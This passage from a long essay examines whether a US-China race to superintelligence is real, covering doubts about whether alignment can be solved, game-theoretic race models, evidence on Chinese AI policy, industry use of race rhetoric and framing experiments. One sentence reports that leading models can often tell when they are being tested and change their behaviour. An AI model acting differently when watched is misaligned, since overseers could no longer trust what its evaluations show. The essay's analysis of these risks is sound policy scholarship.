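A government convinced of all this might still hope to solve the problem with enough money and talent. The Manhattan Project had a clear goal, and in July 1945 its scientists could see that the bomb worked. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), the philosophers Friederich and Dung question whether alignment is that kind of goal. They think that alignment may be a matter of degree, that engineers may be unable to tell whether a system is aligned, and that the problem may not be mainly technical or realistically solvable. They also think that assuming otherwise, as people often do, may lead societies to build and deploy AI faster than is responsible.

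Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, so a model that passes may act differently in use. A system that is aligned today may also not stay aligned. Rendall and colleagues worry that early success would make governments complacent, as decades without a nuclear war have done. Großmann (2026) goes much further in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He argues that people lack a stable set of values for AI to match, that alignment is unsolvable wherever it is defined concretely, and that even if it were solved, harm would still arise from the interactions of many people and machines.

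If Großmann is right, both a crash programme and the plan to have rivals share their solutions would fail. Friederich and Dung's milder claim is also a problem for the view that everyone wins or loses together. If alignment comes in degrees, a careful developer's system may be much safer than a careless one's, so it matters again who builds advanced AI first.

### Whose AI, and whose values

Even if engineers learn to control superintelligence, alignment only makes a system serve its users or designers, who may want to spy on their citizens or conquer a neighbour. Solving alignment, the problem that worries safety researchers, would then give one government the power that Aschenbrenner fears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that evidence that AI is unlikely to take over could even make catastrophic misuse more likely.

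For this reason some critics think that the shared-risk frame hides conflicts over power. People who speak of humanity's interest in safe AI can avoid saying who will own it, who will set its goals and who can overrule them. AlgorithmWatch, for example, argues in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that treating superintelligence as destiny makes it the most urgent question for humanity, ahead of democratic governance. It points out that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, has given $336 million to safety research focused on alignment. That sum doesn't prove that anyone neglected democracy. But a danger to the whole species can make other disputes look petty, and the companies that create the danger benefit if nobody asks about their role in it.

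Some writers who stress the shared danger also ask who has a stake in which company wins. In her *Time* essay, Grace argues that it may matter little to most people whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a great deal. She warns the public not to let those researchers and investors make the decision.

Misuse of AI and seizures of power are deliberate acts, unlike an accidental loss of control. Bengio lists threats including an adversary that attacks with AI, propaganda that undermines elections, and a company or faction that uses the first superintelligence to put itself above the law. He argues that governments must deal with all the threats together, because racing to beat an adversary could increase the dangers to democracy and the danger of rogue AI. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could empower dictators at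 home. The person misusing AI or seizing power might be the president, whom victory over China would strengthen.

These are good replies to anyone who offers racing as the answer to misuse, but they do less to defend the claim that all sides win or lose together, since a successful coup has winners. The claim fits loss of control best. It also fits a war that neither government wants and some crimes by third parties such as terrorists. Brundage expects that a stolen model might be good enough to help terrorists design a pathogen, and he thinks the United States and China share an interest in preventing such thefts, even though each will sometimes want to hack the other. Rivals also conflict over how to divide the benefits of safe AI, which realists call the problem of relative gains.

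### Planning for something nobody can define

James Fearon, whose chapter appears in the same collection as Brundage's, has a different objection. He asks how anyone can "constructively define" something that, by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues think he uses this as a reason to discount the threat, and reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk.

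That is a reply to anyone who thinks an undefined danger must be a small one. It is less useful to an official who has to decide which projects to restrict. But people can plan for a danger they don't understand if they have something to observe. Cities quarantined ships against plague for centuries before anyone knew what caused it. Brundage's proposals work in a similar way. He wants minimum security standards for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects, and for governments to track the specialised chips they need. Governments could do both without agreeing on a definition of superintelligence.

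Fearon's doubt also counts against racing. If nobody can define superintelligence well enough to plan around it, the promise of reaching it first can't justify enormous risks.

### If the other side builds anyway

When physicists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. During the Cold War, people who said "Better dead than Red" had the opposite preference. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, worry that officials in an AI race might share the Cold War preference and accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

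Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. In their illustrative payoffs, racing is the better response to a rival that races, and no worse than restraint when the rival holds back, even after they have counted the extra dangers and lowered the value of winning. They rely on deterrence and cooperation to make restraint the better choice. They also note that the payoffs don't account for the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival.

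Katzke and Futerman give an example of how hard the problem is. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build. It would hold back if inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent, or if it learned that haste had raised its own risk of losing control above 20 per cent.

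## When racing pays: a model of the choice

The government in Katzke and Futerman's example builds because it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control of AI. If it thought domination less than half as bad, a 20 per cent chance of it would be less bad than a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and the government would hold back. So the choice depends on how bad the government thinks a rival's success would be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman represent this as a number, which they call enmity, in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016).

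### Trading safety for speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the chance that its AI works safely, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The other teams never finish their AIs, so they cannot cause one.

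A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival builds safe AI first, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes more likely to win, which matters to it in proportion to e, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does win. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. In that equilibrium every team takes precautions of μ/(en), or complete precautions if that exceeds 1, where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest skill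 a team can have. When μ is large, skill therefore matters more than cutting corners. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If e falls to 0.5, both teams take complete precautions and the risk disappears.

The table gives the chance of disaster that their formulas produce when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
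|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With enmity e = 0.5 and skill importance μ = 6, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five.

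Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows how anyone is doing. When everyone knows, the leader takes precautions equal to its lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. If it took more, the team in second place would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. A leader that is 0.3 ahead takes full precautions when e is 0.3, but only half as many when e is 0.6. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of spending a lead on safety, but it shows a difficulty with that idea, because the same precautions require a bigger lead when rivals dread each other's victory more.

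The result about knowledge depends on the assumption that the best score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let a better score improve a state's odds without guaranteeing victory. Two states that learn each other's capabilities may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and cut corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly settles the race. Openness between American and Chinese laboratories would therefore be riskier in the world Aschenbrenner expects, where a lead of a few months could be decisive, than in the long contest Anthropic describes.

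### A worked example

A simpler version of the model, in which two countries each choose to be careful or to race, shows how enmity changes the decision. The numbers are invented for illustration. The payoffs are still 1 for a country's own safe win, 1 − e for its rival's and 0 for catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both sides are careful, 25 per cent if only one races and 30 per cent if both race. If there is no catastrophe, the two sides are equally likely to win when they make the same choice, and a lone racer wins 90 per cent of the time. When both are careful, for example, each has an expected payoff of 0.95 × (½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − e)), which is 0.95 − 0.475e.

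| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected payoff | e = 0.1 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 0.95 − 0.475e | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Race | Careful | 0.75 − 0.075e | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Careful | Race | 0.75 − 0.675e | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Race | Race | 0.70 − 0.35e | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

If its rival is careful, a country that races loses 0.20 from the added danger and gains 0.40e from better odds of winning, so racing is worthwhile only if e is above 0.5. If its rival is already racing, the country loses only 0.05 by joining in and gains 0.325e, so racing is worthwhile once e is above about 0.15.

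When e is below 0.15, care is the best choice for each country even if its rival races, so neither needs a treaty.

When e is between 0.15 and 0.5, each country does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, while either can leave and catch a hare alone. Both countries prefer mutual care, and neither would break it, but a country that expects its rival to race will race too. Katzke and Futerman see this trust dilemma in a race to superintelligence. The countries need more trust as e rises. At 0.2, a country should be careful if it thinks there is at least an 11 per cent chance that its rival will be. That threshold rises to 37 per cent at 0.3 and 67 per cent at 0.4.

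When e is above 0.5, racing is best whatever the rival does, yet both countries would be better off if both were careful. At e = 0.8, each gets 0.42 if both race and 0.57 if both are careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two suspects each do better by betraying the other, though both would do better if both kept silent. A promise between the countries would not help by itself, since each would gain by breaking it.

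Now suppose that haste adds no danger, so the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent whatever anyone does. A country then gains 0.38e by racing, whether its rival races or is careful, so racing is the better choice for any e above 0. This is no longer a dilemma, because two racing countries do exactly as well as two careful ones.

### What a frame can change

In this example, a frame can lead a government from care to racing, or back, without any change in the technology, by changing beliefs about how bad the rival's success would be and how much danger haste adds. Describing a Chinese lead as the end of freedom raises e. Describing safety rules as red tape lowers the extra risk that people attribute to haste, while describing superintelligence as something nobody can control yet raises it. The Anh Han and colleagues, who study incentives in technology races, warn that believing in an AI race,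 real or not, can make people feel obliged to cut corners.

The two beliefs can offset each other. If a lone racer's risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent instead of 25 per cent, racing against a careful rival would be the better choice once e passed 0.13 instead of 0.5. But even a government at e = 1 should stay careful alongside a careful rival if racing alone would raise the risk above about 47 per cent. So people can agree about the Chinese Communist Party, or about the risks of AI, and still disagree about racing.

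In the example, only the extra risk from racing counts against it, since a high risk that stays the same at any speed is no reason to slow down. If the chance of catastrophe were 40 per cent in every case, racing would still be the better choice for any e above 0. A campaigner who persuades a government that AI might kill everyone gives it no reason to be careful unless the government also believes that going slower would help.

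That conclusion assumes that somebody will build the AI either way. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, considers a choice in which both sides can decline to build. Declining avoids the whole risk of catastrophe, so the total risk matters. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of a catastrophe, and q the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival has stopped, building brings W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q, so stopping is better when q is above W/(W + D). Someone who thinks catastrophe is as bad as victory is good should therefore join a mutual pause if q is above 50 per cent. For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent.

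That threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because nobody loses if nobody builds. But how bad losing would be does matter once one side doubts that the other will pause. With q at 20 per cent, catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, and losing as bad as winning is good, a country should pause if it is at least 44 per cent sure that its rival will. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, it would have to be 71 per cent sure. A government's fear of its rival matters in both models, but inspectors can do more to reduce that fear if stopping is possible. Whether rivals can stop, or can only slow down, depends on politics and detection and can't be worked out from the model.

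### When a rival's race has already done the damage

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon from the American research organisation RAND, reduces the problem to one inequality. In the model, exactly one of two countries will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If either speeds up by neglecting safety, both lose c. A careful country facing a hasty one has a chance x, less than one half, of developing AGI. A country gains by speeding up against a careful rival when (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, both countries can settle on being careful.

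Enmity in this model is the gap between A and B. With A = 1, B = 1 − e, x = 0.1 and c = 0.2, racing is the better choice above e = 0.5, as in the worked example. But however small the enmity, a country does better to race if its rival races, because one hasty country brings the whole cost c on both and the other can prevent none of it by staying careful. In the worked example, a second racer raises the risk from 25 to 30 per cent, which gives a country with little enmity a reason to stay out. Abraham and colleagues say that changing the assumption that one racer brings the whole cost would alter the game. The assumption matters because a government that thinks its rival has already made the world unsafe may conclude that its own haste adds no danger.

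The title refers to only one of the two games that their inequality allows. Their policy advice is less gloomy, since they expect incentives to favour speed only until the two governments agree on the dangers and can check each other's behaviour.

### The dangerous laggard

Most models give each country a single decision, but real countries can also wait and learn. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, once it has learned enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The payoffs are 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for disaster, each one less than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Here too, more enmity never lowers the risk.

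They find that a small lead can be more dangerous than a tie. When enmity is high and the trailing state's technology gives it a real chance, it will gamble by deploying that technology before understanding it. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, and the risk would fall. A state too far behind to have much hope doesn't gamble. Armstrong and colleagues found that a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, because in their model a team with a lower score never wins and so can't do any damage. If a trailing state can still deploy something, its recklessness also adds to the risk.

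Export controls meant to keep China behind might make it the desperate laggard if they hold it one step back, or lead it to give up if they hold it far back, and nobody knows which would happen. Stafford and colleagues consider whether middle powers should help the laggard catch up or help the leader get further ahead, but they warn against reading too much into the model and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

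Safety research can also backfire. In one of their calculations, with e at 0.3, if the most powerful version has a risk of disaster above about 20 per cent each time a state tries it, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead. If the risk is below about 17 per cent, both deploy that version at every stage. Making the technology a little safer could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, because they would deploy the dangerous version anyway. Rendall and colleagues expect rivals to share ways of controlling AI, but this result suggests that rivals should sometimes wait to share a method until it reduces the risk a lot. The calculation assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour open to them, so real states could do worse.

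### What the models leave out

None of these models includes an inspector. An inspector could be enough to prevent racing in the stag-hunt range, but not above e = 0.5. At e = 0.8, a government that is certain its rival is careful still gains 0.12 by racing, so an agreement would need a penalty greater than that. Inspections also reveal how far the rival has got, which Armstrong and colleagues think can make a close race worse, though they accept that secrecy makes trust harder.

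Governments may also misjudge each other. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards. Suppose instead that two governments both have e = 0.3, but each believes the other's e is 0.8. Each expects the other to race whatever happens, so each races, although both wanted mutual care and would have kept to it. An American politician who tries to win votes by talking about beating China may therefore change China's choice, even if the talk doesn't change American policy.

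Both governments also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. If AGI is probably far off, each country can restrain the other by threatening to respond to a single betrayal by racing for ever, as long as two careful countries do better before AGI arrives than two hasty ones. If AGI may arrive in the next round, the threat deters very little. Convincing both governments that AGI is close therefore weakens this restraint, even if their enmity and the dangers of haste stay the same.

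Trust gets harder with more countries and companies. If ten developers are each independently 90 per cent likely to be careful, the chance that all ten are is only 35 per cent. Stafford and colleagues report that their main results hold with more than two states, but that the safest arrangement may then be two leaders and one laggard.

Countries in these models can speed up or slow down but can't interfere with a rival's work. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND, adds sabotage to a one-off game between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but Root finds that both countries end up sabotaging each other.

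Finally, each country has a single value of e, as though everyone in it agreed. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments steer their companies, but two laboratories in California may race each other even if Washington and Beijing both want to be careful. Within one government, officials who fear China may disagree with others who want to sell it chips. Leaders may also value the payoffs differently from the public. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual live almost for ever instead of dying of old age. Someone who expects that would have a reason to avoid delay that none of these models includes.

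## Who says there is a race, and what the story does

A government that expects its rival to race will often do best by racing too, even if the expectation is mistaken, so it matters whether China is racing. American politicians and executives usually speak as though China obviously is, but many people who study Chinese AI policy doubt it.

The doubters accept that China competes. In 2017 its State Council, or cabinet, set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. But a country can compete for customers and researchers, and in military uses of AI, without trying to reach superintelligence first and dominate everyone else. Aschenbrenner's argument requires a rival that is trying to get there first and dominate, or soon will be.

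Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned early about talk of an AI race in *An AI race for strategic advantage*. They treated a race and talk of a race as separate hazards, since either could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that the talk had some basis, because companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced large ambitions. They wanted to describe AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration instead.

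Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, has since taken a firmer position. In *The most dangerous fiction*, which he circulated in 2025 and published as a book chapter in 2026, he compares the rhetoric of the race with the reality. He concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues.

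### Who tells the story

Ó hÉigeartaigh then wrote *When the chips are down* (April 2026) with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, about technology companies' part in the race story. It traces the story through advertisements, industry papers, congressional hearings and lobbying, and looks at what companies asked for each time they told it. Lu presented much of the material in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer.

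The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, while testifying to the Senate about a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres.

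People who profit from a belief can still be right, and Lu accepts that some of them are sincere. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

Companies helped create the story, but *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of the academic and policy literature, found that the framing came largely from state actors and policy pundits, who saw AI as key to national security and ideological competition. The two accounts can be reconciled because many of the same people have worked in both government and industry. Eric Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence after running Google, and Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to a senior White House post on technology.

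### What China is doing

In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, report that most influential policy advisers in China do not think AGI is imminent, and that the country's leaders have not made it a national priority. The government has concentrated on getting businesses to use AI, partly to move the economy away from cheap exports. They found no sign of a large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project.

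Chinese planning documents mostly support them. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread through whole economies and which no country could keep to itself for long. Lu adds that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need.

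China also encourages its companies to give models away, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all published strong ones that anyone can download. A government that expected a model to bring it world domination would be unlikely to want it published. A country that is behind can win users and influence by giving away what the leader sells, so the policy fits the long contest on several fronts that Anthropic describes.

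Much of this case comes from a small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote four of the works on the race discussed so far, Hashim edits Transformer, and Rendall and colleagues rely on both of the 2026 studies. Rendall's co-authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already written in 2025 that they did not think a race to AGI was under way. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research organisations that Lu thinks shaped the Biden administration's view of China. But specialists at Carnegie and Brookings, two large American think tanks, told Lu much the same about Beijing's priorities. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also doubts that there is a decisive finish line, though he calls the competition and its risks real.

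Some evidence does point to Chinese interest in AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites two signs of official interest: the Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) of investment, and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. Such travel restrictions are what one would expect in a race, although Rendall and colleagues still see nothing like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

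Spending points the other way, but it is hard to interpret. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese laboratories would be unwise to bet everything on scale because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is why they spend less, they might change course once they had the chips. Others seem to disagree with Silicon Valley about the science. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for AGI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks true AGI needs a body to act in the world.

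On the evidence up to the spring of 2026, some Chinese companies want AGI, but the state has not organised itself to reach it first. Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, though one that needed most of the country's best chips would be hard to hide. The more serious objection is that China may start racing later. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, and evidence that it hasn't done so yet doesn't refute him. Ó hÉigeartaigh doesn't dismiss that possibility either, but he fears that Americans may bring it about by insisting that China is already racing.

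### Chips as a test of belief

Washington's policy on selling chips to China is better evidence of what it believes than speeches are, because refusing to sell them costs money. A government that believes the first country to reach AGI will dominate the others should not supply its rival with the best hardware for building it. The Biden administration roughly followed this principle when it restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 and later introduced a "diffusion rule" to limit access to American technology around the world.

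The Trump administration has repeatedly loosened the controls, as it did for Nvidia's H200 chips, and Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that it has not consistently adopted a racing posture. They also report that in early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency's cuts to the federal workforce targeted every employee still on probation, which meant dismissing most federal employees who worked on AI.

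Officials have an explanation for the chip sales. Several of them doubt that AGI is near, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea a harmful distraction. David Sacks, then the president's chief adviser on AI, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. If that is the goal, it may be better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to have a reason to make their own. Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, agrees. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the shift partly to American technology executives who had earned as much as they could under the controls. It adds that the controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

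The explanation is coherent, but it describes a contest for customers, in which coming second means losing sales. That does not support the claim that a safety law would hand China the future. If selling advanced chips to its rival is an acceptable risk for the country, a month of testing before a model's release probably is too. Anthropic's position is more consistent on this point, since the company wants tight chip controls and its chief executive has asked for binding safety rules at home.

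Inconsistency doesn't prove that nobody in Washington believes in the race. Some officials who think AGI is close may have lost the argument to colleagues who don't.

### The story as an argument against rules

Technology companies have used the race as an argument against particular rules. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to oppose SB 1047, a state bill to require safety testing of powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The next year the American Edge Project, a group that Meta funds, ran television advertisements about the race while its head argued against a patchwork of state laws. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund with over $100 million to back candidates who favoured the industry's agenda.

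When the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan in March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and cited it in every proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright limits on training data. It warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google more mildly described a global competition and said policy decisions would determine the outcome.

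*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the Regulation Sacrifice, the view that outrunning the adversary matters so much that a state should remove any rule that might slow its own developers. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, sees it in China as well as the United States, which complicates the claim that only Americans talk this way. He accepts that AI is a matter of national security and asks whether deregulation would improve that security. It would do so only if a burst of speed produced a lasting lead, rules slowed companies down substantially, and the added speed did more for security than the safeguards.

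He thinks the lead would not last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Supporters of racing could treat the same figures as a reason to hurry, and the systems' abilities may differ more than their test scores. His evidence that rules do little harm to competitiveness is weaker. It comes largely from research on environmental regulation, which has generally found small effects. A carmaker that spends a year meeting a new emissions standard still has a market afterwards, but someone who expects AGI within two years will worry that a year's delay could lose the race.

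Abiri is most persuasive about what the safeguards protect. Some guard against terrorists and hackers, who would benefit from their removal whichever country was ahead. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which may matter more if AI helps people design pathogens. Dropping that screening would make the country less safe and hardly speed up any AI laboratory.

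Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), who work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry's power, make a similar complaint about military AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They trace engineers' use of risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which someone must act, to Chauncey Starr, an American engineer who had helped develop the Hiroshima bomb. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose people to no more risk than they routinely accept, or about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks while the public and its representatives decide which to accept.

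Americans set strict safety standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now cite a supposed arms race with China as a reason to abandon those standards, and that they have redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" so that their products appear to meet them. If the armed forces then adopt unreliable systems, an adversary can exploit the flaws, and the hurry to stay ahead of China leaves the country weaker. Starr's limits were for power stations, so they may be a better precedent for critical infrastructure, which the paper also covers and on which civilians depend, than for weapons, from which governments have always accepted more danger. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise the shared-risk frame, accusing organisations concerned with "existential" risks of helping to replace established safety methods with speculation.

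### Did it change any decisions?

Officials often mention China when they announce something they would have done anyway. So showing that race talk changed a decision requires some sign that the decision-makers acted on the argument, such as their own account of their reasons or a change of policy that followed a change of mind.

The chip controls of October 2022 come closest. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, by the technology analyst Paul Triolo in the Cairo Review, describes how policy discussion in 2021 and 2022 moved from the misuse of advanced AI in general to the danger that China in particular might misuse it, or reach AGI first. The government then tried both to help American companies get ahead and to slow China down. Axios journalists who spoke privately with senior Biden officials in January 2025 reported that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".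 That is the officials' own account, but they gave it as they left office, when it was flattering to describe their work as serving a single grand purpose. Lu reports that alarm about AGI grew in the administration after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. That alarm therefore explains the later controls better than the first ones, which a more ordinary fear of China's military might have produced by itself.

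Companies tell the story of a race to escape rules, but it can also lead officials to impose more of them, as it did in this case. The government stopped American chipmakers from selling to a large market, and Nvidia called the controls misguided.

Trump decided to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI before DeepSeek's R1 became a justification for it, so the repeal is a weaker example of the opposite effect than it first seems. Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the order required AI companies to make basic safety reports, and that Trump rescinded it as one of his first acts in office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, and DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that startled American investors, on the day of the repeal. Sacks later said that R1 proved the president right.

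Other cases are less clear. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but he said he did so because it covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while Wang and others were warning about China, but AI also improved enormously in those years. The administration's Action Plan granted several of the industry's wishes, including faster approval of data centres, but Trump had ordered officials to remove obstacles to AI development two months before OpenAI submitted its list.

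The race argument failed outright in one case. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Race talk seems to work best on decisions that a few officials can make alone, and less well where legislators must answer to voters and their own states.

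Race talk may also change decisions in Beijing. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. One Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it comes from the country American officials say they are reacting to.

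## Experiments on war, race and cooperation wording

The Chinese participant in Shanghai thought that American race talk had weakened the case for safety there, but too much else was changing that summer for anyone to measure its effect. Experimenters can measure the effect of wording by describing the same situation in different words to randomly assigned groups. If the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

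### The name of a game

In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross tested how the name of a prisoner's dilemma game affects cooperation. American students played several rounds with the same payoffs and rules, but half were told it was the Community Game and half the Wall Street Game. In the first round, about two thirds of the Community players cooperated, compared with about one third of the Wall Street players. The name also had a strong effect on Israeli pilots. People who knew the players could not predict who would cooperate, and they expected the name to matter far less than it did. According to Aaron (2024), in *Wall Street Game Teaching Note*, most Wall Street players ended with lower scores, individually and collectively.

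Liberman and colleagues had only a few dozen players in each experiment, so the true gap could be much smaller. But Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found the same pattern in *Social framing effects* (2012), using a "Stock Market Game" as the competitive version, and tested why it happens. The name made no difference when only one of the two players had a choice to make, or when the players moved in turn. So the word "community" seems to give each player a clue about what the other will do, rather than make people more generous. Many people are willing to cooperate if they expect the other player to.

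Two governments in the middle range of the worked example have the same problem. With enmity at 0.3, a country should be careful if it thinks its rival is at least 37 per cent likely to be careful too. A government that expected its rival to cooperate as often as the Wall Street players did would race, while one that expected the Community rate would be careful, even though the technology and the payoffs were the same.

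That comparison overstates the power of words, because both players in the laboratory hear the same name for the game from the same experimenter, and each can assume that the other has heard it too. Washington and Beijing have no such common source. If American officials start talking about a shared danger while their Chinese counterparts are still reading about a race for dominance, neither side can tell from the new wording what the other will do. A joint statement would resemble the experiment more than a speech by one government would.

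### Beasts, viruses and a war on warming

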